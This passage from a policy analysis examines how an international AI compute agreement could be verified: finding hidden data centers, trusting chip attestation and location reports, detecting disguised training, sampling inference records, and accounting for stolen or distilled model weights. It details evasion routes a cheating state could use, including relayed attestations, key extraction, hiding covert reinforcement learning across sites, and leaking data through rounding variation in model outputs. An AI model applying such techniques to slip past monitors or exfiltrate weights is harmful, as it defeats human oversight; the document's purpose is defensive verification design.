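Existing power cables could carry enough electricity to a data center on the seabed, and seawater would cool it. Repairs are the main obstacle. If faults were as frequent per chip as in Meta's Llama 3.1 training run, they would interrupt a run on 100,000 chips about 47 times a day. Servers in Microsoft's experimental capsule off Orkney failed at an eighth of the rate of servers at comparable sites on land, but the capsule's nitrogen atmosphere would not prevent faults in optical links, which technicians often fix by hand. A state would have to install many spare parts and links and accept long repair delays.

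Once such a site was running, it might be very hard to find. Teague and colleagues calculate that a current of about 0.17 meters a second would dilute 200 megawatts of heat enough to keep the surface temperature within its natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, the surface would warm by 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, which a satellite could detect.

Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers from 5 to 20 kilometers away. Microphones that close would mostly be inside the country's territorial waters, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations make a similar noise. A small underwater vehicle with sonar could identify the capsules, but inspectors would need permission to use one.

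Construction is much more conspicuous. A site for 100,000 H100e would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each. Teague and colleagues estimate that 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines and so have shipyards suitable for building the capsules. Only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, and satellites can track them even if their crews switch off the transponders. A state would avoid much of this scrutiny if it laid its cables before an agreement took effect, under the pretext of building a wind farm.

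### Building time and better chips

The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years. Converting an existing building is faster. xAI says that in 2024 it set up 100,000 chips in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days.

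Building in secret would take longer. As a rough guess, fitting 10,000 H100e into an ordinary industrial building would take six months to a year, and building a disguised or buried site for 100,000 would take two to four years. Free satellite images are coarse but frequent, and they can show land clearing and new buildings, so a verifier would probably have at least a year to notice a large new site. It would have far less time if the state had finished the building before the agreement and only needed to move in the chips.

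Sites are also getting smaller for the same amount of compute. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which chips do about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects a similar pace for that site, from about 1.2 kilowatts per H100e before cooling now to about 0.44 in 2028. If the trend held for five years, 100,000 H100e would need about 11 megawatts instead of 120, close to the limit of Clymer's classifier.

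That applies only to a state that can get new chips. If an agreement tracked chip production, a cheating state might have only the chips it hid at the start, and their power needs would not fall. Not everyone's hardware improves as fast as Google's, either. Epoch AI's projection for Horinger implies slightly more power per H100e in 2028 than today.

### Finding buildings or tracking chips

Rahman writes that frontier-scale data centers cannot be hidden because they use too much power and land. Baker and colleagues think sites that are underwater or otherwise well concealed would be hard to find with satellites and inspections. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for buildings. Much of this disagreement disappears once each claim specifies the size of data center it covers.

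Rahman's claim is about the largest sites, which now hold more than a million H100e. Scher and Thiergart consider linked clusters of about 5,000 chips, with each cluster drawing about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 chips would be easy to find and 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten broadly agree about sites that nobody is trying to hide, but cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

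| Site | If the state makes no effort to hide it | If it makes a serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | obvious | very unlikely to stay secret |
| 100,000 H100e | easy to find | hard to hide, but possible for a few years |
| 10,000 H100e | usually found | could well stay secret |
| 1,000 H100e | often missed | probably secret until somebody talks |

The right-hand column is a judgment, since nobody has published a test against a state that was trying to hide a data center. Its entries should worry a verifier enforcing a low limit, because 10,000 H100e can perform 10^24 FLOP in three days. For a verifier that only wants to stop a rival from overtaking the leaders, the first two rows matter more, and they are fairly reassuring.

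Scher and Thiergart give two more reasons to track chips. When they wrote, more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI, so a search for data centers would mostly find irrelevant ones, including classified government sites. Fewer than 20 factories make AI chips, so it is easier to monitor chips as they leave the factory. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the United States and China could together trace 98.5% of existing chips, mostly by finding them in giant data centers and otherwise through customer records. With a world stock of 50 million H100e, the remaining 1.5% would still be 750,000 H100e.

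However, a secret site would mostly hold smuggled or undeclared chips, which are the hardest to track. Searching for large data centers helps even when it finds none, because it discourages a state from putting those chips in one place. By Epoch AI's measure of the losses from dispersal, 100,000 H100e spread over twenty sites would do the work of about 56,000 in a single building.

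## Judging whether chips' own reports can be trusted

If the verifier accepts false reports from a state's chips, the state could move a chip to a secret site while the register still showed it at a declared one. It could also leave the chip where it was and train a forbidden model on it, without needing a hidden building.

### How a chip proves what it is

Nvidia gives each of its recent AI chips a unique secret key, fused into the silicon. The chip can sign a message with this key, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the key. When the chip starts, a safeguard called secure boot lets it load only firmware (its built-in software) that Nvidia has signed, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. Attestation then takes five steps:

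1. The verifier sends the chip a random number, so that the chip cannot answer with an old report.
2. The chip computes a short code, or measurement, from its firmware. Any change to the firmware changes the code.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with its key.
4. The verifier checks the signature, and checks Nvidia's certificate that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with Nvidia's published value for approved firmware.

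The Nvidia developer forum post *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* lists the steps in this order. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls the published values "golden" measurements.

Such a report identifies the chip and its firmware but does not show whether the chip is training a model or running one. Baker and colleagues suggest system software that would also log each job and sign the log. Nobody has yet solved the problem of recognizing model weights and training data that an owner has disguised.

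### What a location report can show

A location report adds a time limit to attestation, so that a quick answer shows the chip is near the server that sent the request. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that a slow answer doesn't show where the chip is, because the owner can add delay. In its tests on rented machines, timing from 167 servers placed one Nvidia chip within 270 kilometers of its declared site and another within 44 kilometers.

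The verifier has to set the time limit above the slowest honest answer, and a state could use the slack to move a chip undetected. *5G CATS* (2026) proposes timing chips over the mobile phone network, and in simulation this reduced the variation in honest answers to 2.6 milliseconds. At 100 kilometers per millisecond, that would still hide a move of up to about 260 kilometers. If a chip erased its key after one late answer, honest chips would soon disable themselves, so *5G CATS* proposes judging each chip on a series of answers.

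Location reports are therefore much better at catching smuggling than diversion within a country. If a state moves a chip from a declared data center to a secret site 50 kilometers away, its reply takes only half a millisecond longer. To detect the move, the verifier would need its own timing server inside the declared building. It would also have to guard the server, since anyone who controls a timing server can falsify its measurements, as Avellar and Grunewald warn.

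Governments and companies are adopting location checks for export control, where they work best. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In November 2026 Nvidia said that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where their chips are (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The American export control agency will use the results in audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

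Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require location checks on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

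### Why a state that owns the chip is the hardest adversary

Cloud companies already use attestation to reassure customers. It is part of confidential computing, in which a processor runs a program in a sealed-off area, called a secure enclave, that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that enclaves separate whoever runs the machine from whoever controls the data. Under a treaty, the verifier would be in the customer's position and the state in the cloud company's.

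Unlike a cloud company, a cheating state has a strong reason to take its own servers apart, and it can practice for years on spare chips in a laboratory. If the manufacturer is in its territory, the state may also be able to order the manufacturer to help. Nvidia did not design its protections for this situation. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope, and Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an owner with the right laboratory equipment might be able to extract the key.

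People with far fewer resources than a state have broken similar protections. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated a certified Intel security component. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's protections. Baker and colleagues also found that AI chip companies rarely invite leading outside researchers to attack their products. But security can improve. Hackers regularly broke the iPhone's secure boot in the early 2010s and now rarely manage it on an updated phone.

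### Four ways a report can be false

A state that extracts a chip's signing key can use an ordinary computer to sign reports in the chip's name. It can instead alter the chip's software to produce false reports, but to do so it has to get around secure boot or change the software after secure boot has checked it. It can also relay the verifier's question to a genuine chip elsewhere and return that chip's answer. A compromised manufacturer can issue valid keys and sign firmware that produces false reports, so every check succeeds.

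| Failure | What the state could falsely claim | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted key | a chip is at a declared site, idle or running approved software, when it is really working somewhere else | an inspector asks to see the chip, or finds a broken seal |
| Altered software | a chip at a declared site logs all its work | power use or network traffic that doesn't match the log |
| Relayed report | a dummy or substitute machine is a registered chip | a late answer, or a test with the network unplugged |
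| Compromised manufacturer | almost anything about every chip of that make, including its speed | dismantled samples, records from independent suppliers |

### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on confidential computing: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. In each, the attacker put a device between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and Battering RAM worked on servers with an older type of memory. TEE.fail, which a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published in October, worked on the latest Intel and AMD server processors. CyberInsider reports that the equipment for TEE.fail cost less than $1,000 and included secondhand parts.

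The team extracted secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys, from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted, according to The Hacker News (2025). The keys belonged to Intel and AMD processors, so the attack did not show that anyone can read the key inside an Nvidia chip. But Nvidia's confidential computing relies on one of those processors to attest the rest of the server, and SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the attack therefore breaks Nvidia's attestation too. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* adds that an attacker could relay a valid report from a different Nvidia chip.

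The vendors did not promise a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. This is defensible for companies whose customers trust their data center's guards. But two months before TEE.fail appeared, Nertney and Mandakolathur named protection against devices that read memory traffic as one of Nvidia's goals.

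Intel responded differently to TDXRay, an attack in which a dishonest operator infers what a protected program is doing without adding any hardware. In April 2026 it said that well-written software can prevent the attack (Intel, *TDXRay*, 2026). Under a treaty, this kind of leak would matter most if the verifier ran secret tests on the state's machines, because the state could learn the tests and prepare for them.

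Security updates help less against a state than against a thief. When a researcher claimed in 2024 to have extracted root keys from an Intel enclave, Intel (2024) replied that the machines lacked the latest fixes and that the researchers had physical access. A cheating state also has physical access to its machines, and it can choose not to install the fixes. The verifier would have to set a deadline for each update and reject reports from outdated firmware.

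### One chip or a whole generation

If a state has to extract keys one chip at a time, the number of chips it can divert grows slowly. Suppose a team needs a day per chip and the chip still works afterwards. This rate is only an illustration, because nobody has published a figure. Ten teams could extract keys from 3,650 chips in a year. If these were H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10^25 FLOP in about three months. A method that destroyed the chip would be nearly useless for diversion, because the state would have a valid key but no working chip to hide.

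A state also needs a separate key for each chip it removes. Commercial customers mostly want to know whether a machine is genuine, so one stolen key can work for many fakes. A treaty register would list every chip individually, so a thousand machines with the same identity would stand out.

A flaw in the design is much more serious, because it affects every chip of that generation. The H800s and H20s that China bought legally are all from Nvidia's Hopper generation and together equal about 340,000 H100e. If the verifier relied on reports alone and China found such a flaw in Hopper, all of these chips would go unmonitored. Together, at 35% utilization, they could repeat the training of Grok 3 in under six weeks. They would already have buildings, power and cooling, so satellite images would show nothing new.

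Nvidia could correct a flaw in ordinary firmware with an update, but the first code that a chip runs is often permanent, so a flaw there could require replacing the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s, about as many data center chips as Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

A compromised manufacturer could undermine reports from even more chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 880,000 H100e of chips in 2026, and foreign inspectors would have little reason to trust reports that depended on Huawei's word. Chinese inspectors would have the same doubt about reports from the roughly 14 million H100e that five American companies held at the end of 2025, since American firms designed nearly all of those chips.

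Verification that relies on confidential computing would miss some chips even if nobody broke its security. Nvidia introduced the feature with its Hopper chips, so China's roughly 319,000 A100s and A800s do not have it.

### Identifying chips without a key

Tee and Happel propose replacing the key with a physical fingerprint. Tiny manufacturing differences affect the order in which parts of a chip finish when started together. Before sale, the manufacturer would record how each chip responds to many random inputs. The verifier would later send one of those inputs and compare the chip's response with the record. A state could not extract this fingerprint as it could a key, but it might learn to simulate it.

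In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, a single fingerprinting run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and using the better of two runs identified it every time. This is promising but far from a working system. If the single-run failure rate of 1.2% held across a million chips, checking each chip once would raise about 12,000 false alarms. Nobody has tested whether the fingerprints stay the same as chips age or change temperature.

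The test is also vulnerable to speedups. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a state that ran it 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 kilometers. Tee and Happel suggest keeping several fingerprint tests in reserve, so that a state could never be sure it had beaten all of them.

### Seals, inspections and separate devices

The attacks of 2025 required someone to open a server. A sealed case that shows when anyone has opened it would make such attacks riskier, provided that it enclosed the whole server, including the ordinary processor and its memory. Inspectors would check the seals for a random sample of chips. If the state had opened the cases of 3,650 chips in a stock of a million, a sample of about 820 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This assumes that the state cannot replace a broken seal without leaving a trace.

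A stronger enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart describe putting a secure processor inside such an enclosure to monitor the chip beside it. They think engineers could design and test one version in under two years, then fit it to existing chips.

During a visit, inspectors can also test a chip by unplugging the machine from the network, which rules out a relay, and giving the chip a large calculation. A small computer with a stolen key could sign a report but could not finish the calculation as quickly as an H100. Video inspections are cheaper but easier to fake. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI-generated footage could replace live video, so they recommend asking staff to do unscripted things on camera.

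None of this would expose a manufacturer that built a weakness into every chip. To detect this, Baker and colleagues suggest dismantling a random sample, photographing the circuits layer by layer and comparing them with the declared design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so they propose examining several copies in parallel and concentrating on the part that holds the security functions. The two sides could also jointly measure the approved firmware, so the verifier would not have to trust the manufacturer's values.

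Separate monitoring devices avoid much of the problem, because the verifier could choose who makes them. They can also be much simpler than an AI chip, which makes them easier to secure, and designers would not have to sacrifice the AI chip's speed. But they can only infer from outside what the chip is doing.

Baker and colleagues say today's chips may be secure enough, but they expect design flaws that can't be repaired in existing hardware. This supports Scher and colleagues' plan to rely on physical inspections first. Even imperfect reports are useful, because inspectors can use missing or wrong ones to decide where to go. A correct report from a chip controlled by a determined state is weak evidence, and should never be a reason to cancel an inspection.

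## Finding forbidden training inside permitted work

If a state leaves its chips at declared sites and lies only about the jobs they run, its hidden compute is the chip time that the verifier cannot match to permitted work.

### What a state could misreport

The most direct lie is to train a forbidden model and report the job as inference. Most agreements would let countries run inference on a huge scale, so a state could hide a training run among many permitted jobs.

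A state could also split a forbidden run into several that each look small enough to be legal. It could stop a run just below the limit, then start a "new" one from the saved weights. Or it could train several specialist models and merge them. Clymer's *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* cites research in which developers trained specialists for about 10,000 H100-hours each before merging them. At 35% utilization, each specialist takes about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, barely above the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval. Eighty such runs total about 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the draft forbids training.

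To connect the pieces of a larger training run, a verifier has to know which weights each piece started from. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper by Cankaya, suggests that developers register a hash of every saved version of a model. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A state could tweak the weights between runs so that the hashes no longer matched, but the verifier could still tell that a run did not start from scratch if the model predicted text well in its first training step.

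A customer can also split a training run across several cloud companies. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the companies can catch this only if each one can recognize training on its own machines.

Forbidden experiments are harder to recognize, because a test of a new training method can look like any other small run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests that inspectors review logs of training data, for example to find AI-written text if the rules limit it. Experiments also need little compute. In three hours, 100 H100s could train a model with a billion parameters on about 60 billion tokens, which is enough to test many ideas. Clymer's estimate that a rack of about 100 chips could train a model the size of GPT-3 every few hours is far too optimistic, because GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which would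 keep 100 H100s busy for more than three months.

Finally, a state could run forbidden training on chips that it reports as idle or as repeating a failed job. A power meter can easily expose chips falsely reported as idle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured an idle Nvidia A100 at 63 to 96 watts in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, and the chip draws up to 400 at full load. A failed job is better cover because it uses full power and leaves no finished result. Meta's Llama 3.1 run had 419 interruptions in 54 days. If each had lasted 15 minutes, about 8% of the run would have been genuine downtime. Inspectors could require operators to keep the logs and saved weights of failed jobs, and then re-run parts of those jobs.

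### How training differs from inference

In a training step, the chips run data through the model (the forward pass), work out how each weight should change (the backward pass), and then change the weights (the optimizer update). Inference needs only the forward pass, so it differs from training in several ways that a verifier can measure.

- **Traffic:** The fast cables that link racks for training can carry about 400 gigabytes a second. Clymer estimates that a rack of 100 H100e running inference needs only about 20 kilobytes of input a second.
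- **Memory:** Training takes roughly 14 gigabytes per billion parameters in Rahman's model of small clusters. The weights alone, which are most of what inference has to store, take 2 gigabytes at 16 bits.
- **Power:** The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a token costs about three times as much as reading it. Training servers also reach their peak power together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training left only 3% of the power budget spare, compared with 21% for inference.

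Two recent experiments tested such signals on single chips and small servers. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of the chips' own counters, such as power, temperature and memory use, once a second. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. The optimizer update stood out most because the chip mainly waits for memory during it, so power dips briefly.

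| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | nine chip models, up to eight chips together | one H200 |
| Recording needed | 5 to 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 98.2% | 97% without disguises |
| Detection of the hardest disguise when new to the classifier | 43% | 48–88%, or 98–100% with an extra rule |
| Main weakness | the state could falsify the counters | someone must guard the sensor |

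In both, the disguise that was hardest to detect was to train only a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, and mix the training steps with real inference. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, four disguises also reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a state that disguised training on 100,000 H100e would get the work of about 31,000 to 72,000.

These results are encouraging, but neither experiment involved a large cluster running many jobs at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models that situation. Training draws power in a regular rhythm that inference lacks, but a heavy inference load can add fluctuations in the same frequency range and make the rhythm harder to detect.

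### Why reinforcement learning blurs the difference

Reinforcement learning blurs these signals because the model uses inference to produce the attempts it is trained on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

Clymer describes how a state could exploit this by keeping 95% of its compute in declared data centers and 5% in secret ones. The declared servers would generate attempts, and the state would send the most useful ones to the secret data centers, where chips would adjust the model's weights. The state would then load the updated model onto the declared servers. If the state had a million H100e, the hidden 50,000 could train the model while up to 950,000 declared H100e generated attempts. Clymer cites research suggesting that a model learns about as fast from the most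 informative 5% of attempts as from all of them.

The state would still have to move data in both directions. If inspectors limited each rack to 100 kilobytes a second, a three-gigabyte model would take about eight hours to load, and Clymer thinks reinforcement learning can work with that delay. But the three-gigabyte figure is based on the state having divided its model into many small, independent parts. A one-terabyte model would take almost four months.

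The state also has to get the attempts past the verifier, which may re-run samples of the servers' output on the declared model. Clymer assumes such checks would have to tolerate a mismatch rate of about 1%, so the state could pass off 1% of its attempts as ordinary errors. Clymer thinks this would be enough, but that is untested, and Clymer also cites an experiment in which learning got worse when developers kept only a sixteenth of the attempts.

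Clymer estimates that any one of three measures would defeat the scheme with today's training methods: accounting for more than 95% of the servers' computation, wiping their memory every few minutes, or cutting the undetected share of their output below 0.01%. Clymer at first doubted that governments could prepare any of these quickly, but later added a note saying that re-running computations and a form of memory check were probably workable.

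### Recording traffic and re-running samples

Cankaya's design combines most of these checks. It would work on existing chips and would not depend on trusting them.

1. Inspectors isolate a group of servers so that only monitored cables connect it to the outside. For inference, a group could be a few hundred chips.
2. A simple device on each cable, called a network tap, computes hashes of all the data that pass and sends only the hashes to the verifier. The state keeps the data.
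3. The state records what each stretch of data was, such as the answer to a particular request.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random, and the state has to produce the data behind them.
5. In a sealed room at the data center, computers chosen separately by the state, the verifier and a third party re-run the work and compare the results with the record.
6. The computers release a verdict only if they all agree.

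The state therefore has to commit to its account before it knows which parts the verifier will check. If it cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check outright. The verifier never sees the models or the customers' messages. The fast chips that re-run the work receive the inputs but not the claimed answer, so a rigged chip cannot copy it.

Cankaya considers zero-knowledge proofs, which show that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the data, as a later replacement for the sealed room. Checking only a sample of requests would keep the compute needed low. With a published proof method, 100 chips could check about 11,000 requests a day, out of the 17 billion that a cluster of 200,000 chips might serve. If all 11,000 passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of the recorded requests were false. The check would not cover work that never appeared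 in the record.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same idea to a whole data center, proposing a gateway on every link to the outside. The gateway would hash the data. It would also overwrite spare fields in network messages and even out their timing, since a state could hide information in either. The gateway is meant to keep the results of secret work from getting out, but it would not show what the chips inside did.

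The largest remaining leak is through the model's own answers. Tiny rounding differences can change the text when an answer is re-run, and a state can hide data in that variation. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a check that cut hidden data to below 0.5% of the output for a model with 30 billion parameters, or about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 chips at full output, Cankaya and colleagues put the total at about 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. That is also about 50 times what Clymer's 0.01% threshold allows. A state could also signal by faking hardware failures, but the normal rate of about 96 failures a day would carry only about a kilobit.

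Software that makes inference exactly repeatable would close most of the larger leak. DeepSeek has published such software for a leading model and reports little slowdown. Nobody has yet built the gateway, though the team thinks a few engineers could build a demo in a few months.

Re-running a computation, however precisely, cannot reveal that a state used a permitted model for forbidden research or to write training data for a secret model, because every answer would match the record. Cankaya regards forbidden use of a permitted model as the hardest violation to detect, and suggests having AI inspectors in the sealed room read the sampled text. A state would try to plant text to mislead them.

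### Limiting links and wiping memory

A verifier could make large training runs impractical instead of inspecting the work. Scher and Thiergart propose fast links within groups of around a hundred chips and slow links between groups. They aim to make large training runs take about 100 times as long while leaving most inference unaffected, though very large models might run slowly. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues also allows limits on chips' speed, memory bandwidth and number formats.

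Low-communication training makes the exact bandwidth limit important. Each site in the Covenant-72B run sent about 2 gigabytes after every 20 minutes of training. That takes 20 seconds at 100 megabytes a second, an ordinary network speed, but five and a half hours at 100 kilobytes a second. The lower speed would still allow text in and out, but the state would have to load its permitted models over a separate, monitored link.

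Wiping memory would remove a hidden model before the state could finish loading or training it. To do this, the verifier fills the servers' memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the answers. A server still holding a secret model would not have room for all the random data. The check has to be very thorough, because a one-gigabyte model takes up only about 0.005% of the memory in a rack of 100 modern chips.

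Clymer's proposal to wipe every few minutes looks impractical. Cankaya estimates that filling the chips' memory and the servers' main memory would take tens of minutes, and filling the storage drives would take hours. A half-hour wipe once a day is more realistic and would take up about 2% of the chips' time.

### Accounting for chip time

Recorded work should add up to roughly what the chips could have done:

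unexplained time = total chip time − time the recorded work needed − confirmed idle time

hidden compute = number of chips × unexplained share of their time

If the verifier cannot explain 2% of the computing time on a cluster of one million H100e, the state could be hiding the work of 20,000 H100e. At 35% utilization, 20,000 H100e would take under two days to perform 10^24 FLOP and about 22 months to match the compute used to train Grok 3.

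That is an upper limit, because some of the unexplained time will be scattered seconds between jobs, which are of little use for a large run, and the state still has to get its results out. But the unexplained 2% could also come from one hall of 20,000 chips training a secret model all year. A verifier should therefore limit unexplained time in each hall or group of racks, as well as across the whole cluster.

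The hard part is estimating how much time the recorded work needed. The verifier can re-run samples and time them, but the timing depends on how efficiently the operator's software uses the chips. If the operator declares 35% utilization but secretly reaches 40%, the same work takes one-eighth less time, which frees 125,000 H100e in a cluster of one million. The verifier would have to time the re-runs on the same hardware with the same settings, and question any setting that seemed deliberately slow.

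Power readings are a weak cross-check. Kimpson and colleagues found that an operation on an A100 used anywhere from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules, depending on the number format and the data. Even among 16-bit operations, energy use varied twofold. A state can run its declared job on data that need little energy, such as long strings of zeros, and use the energy saved for hidden work, so that the total looks like the declared job running on ordinary data.

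In tests, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of an A100's capacity this way. The theoretical limit was 116%, which exceeds 100% because the hidden work used a faster number format. The limit fell to 66% if the hidden work used 16-bit numbers, as training usually does. Re-running the declared work would lower the limit further, but only if the verifier could also measure the chip's clock speed, which nobody can yet do independently.

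| What limits the unexplained time | Share | Hidden in 1 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| A 2% target | 2% | 20,000 |
| Clymer's threshold | 5% | 50,000 |
| Power readings, strictest assumptions | up to 5.9% | 59,000 |
| Utilization understated by five points | 12.5% | 125,000 |
| Power readings, re-running and known clock speed, 16-bit hidden work | up to 23% | 230,000 |
| Power readings and known number format, as tested | at least 41% | 410,000 |

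The rows on power extrapolate from single A100s to a whole cluster, so they are only illustrative. The 5.9% figure also assumes that the hidden work resembles two kinds of computation that Kimpson and colleagues measured. Still, power meters alone fall far short of the 2% target. Reaching it would require a complete record of traffic, accurate re-runs and independent readings from the chips, and nobody has yet tested these together on a large cluster.

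### False alarms and cheating within the margin

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06% of the work that was not training. If a million chips were supposed to be running inference but 20,000 were secretly training, the classifier would wrongly flag about 30,000 chips. At its detection rates for the hardest disguises, it would also flag between 8,600 and 17,400 of the chips that were training, so most alarms would be false. Inspectors could reduce their workload by investigating whole jobs instead of single chips, but they would still need a second method to determine whether each flagged job was training.

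Cankaya points out that a mismatch may come from cheating, a software fault or a random memory error, and that the mismatch alone does not show which. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon make the agreement collapse, while accepting every excuse would let a state blame its cheating on faulty equipment. Cankaya wants the two sides to test the system together beforehand, learn its usual errors, and agree on steps for investigating a mismatch that end in a finding of either fault or malice.

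Frequent checking also leads to a false alarm eventually, even if each check rarely raises one. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a method that adds up the evidence after every response and keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. Within the test's 250 responses, the method quickly detected cruder attacks but missed some that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token.

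Normal errors can hide false work records, as clerical errors can hide missing chips. Suppose 1% of honest work records fail when the verifier re-runs the work, and a state falsifies another 0.3% of records. In 3,000 checks, the cheating would add about nine failures to the expected 30 or so, and would probably escape notice. In 300,000 checks, it would add about 900 failures to the expected 3,000, far more than the normal variation of about 100.

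More checks help only if the verifier knows the honest error rate. If that rate could be anywhere from 1% to 2%, a state could falsify nearly 1% of its work without being detected, however many samples the verifier took. Similarly, uncertainty about honest chip utilization matters more than the number of measurements.

A state could also secretly practice evading detection on a copy of the system. When Rahman and Tajdari gave their attackers full knowledge of the classifier, up to 94% of the disguised training escaped detection. After the defenders retrained the classifier on those attacks, it detected all of them. Cankaya's stored hashes would let a verifier recheck old records with improved classifiers, so a state would have to disguise its work well enough to pass future checks. But a recheck could expose a run months after it finished, when the state already had the model.

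## Accounting for stolen and copied models

A state can avoid most of a covert training run by stealing the weights of a rival's model, or by training its own model on the outputs of a rival's public service (distillation). Either method gives it a more capable model than it could have trained on its hidden chips alone.

### What a thief gets

RAND (2024) studied how to protect weights rather than code or data because the weights combine everything that went into a model. To reproduce them, an attacker would need the training data, the methods and the chips. Training GPT-4 took thousands of chips running for a year. An attacker who already has the weights needs only chips to run them and a description of the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal.

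Running one copy takes few chips. A one-terabyte model, as large as the largest open models, just fits in the memory of the 16 H100s that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows outside a monitored facility.

The thief cannot serve the model widely. At 16 chips a copy, 10,000 hidden H100e could run about 600 copies. That is enough for a research team or a hacking unit, but 10,000 H100e is only about 1% of the compute that OpenAI was probably using for inference at the end of 2025. The thief also does not learn how to build the next model. A later RAND report points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads.

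A stolen model normally goes out of date within months, because its owner releases a better one. Under an agreement that froze AI progress, a stolen model would stay near the frontier for years, so a single theft would be worth more.

Theft also leaves little for inspectors to find, because it involves no shipment or building and a terabyte crosses a gigabit connection in a little over two hours. The best evidence is in the owner's network logs, and an owner who finds it may prefer not to report it. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. The models belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral.

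### How well developers protect weights

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarizes a RAND study in which researchers interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights. The researchers sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level to match each class. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs, SL3 stops cybercrime groups and malicious insiders, and SL5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable states. A major power cheating on an AI treaty would belong to the last class of attacker.

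Developers do not publish the security level they have reached, according to the speaker in *Security*, an undated FAR.AI talk. The public record for 2026 consists mostly of plans. Researchers issued a first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May. In IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, calls for a national effort to reach SL5, which suggests that American developers have not reached it yet. A verifier should assume for now that a capable state could steal the weights of most models if it tried hard enough.

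### Evidence that developers are copying each other's models

There is far more evidence about distillation, because the company that runs the copied model can see the queries it receives. In February 2026, three American developers reported distillation campaigns. OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distillation in a memo to Congress, which Mahmood described in testimony that April. Google reported an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare.

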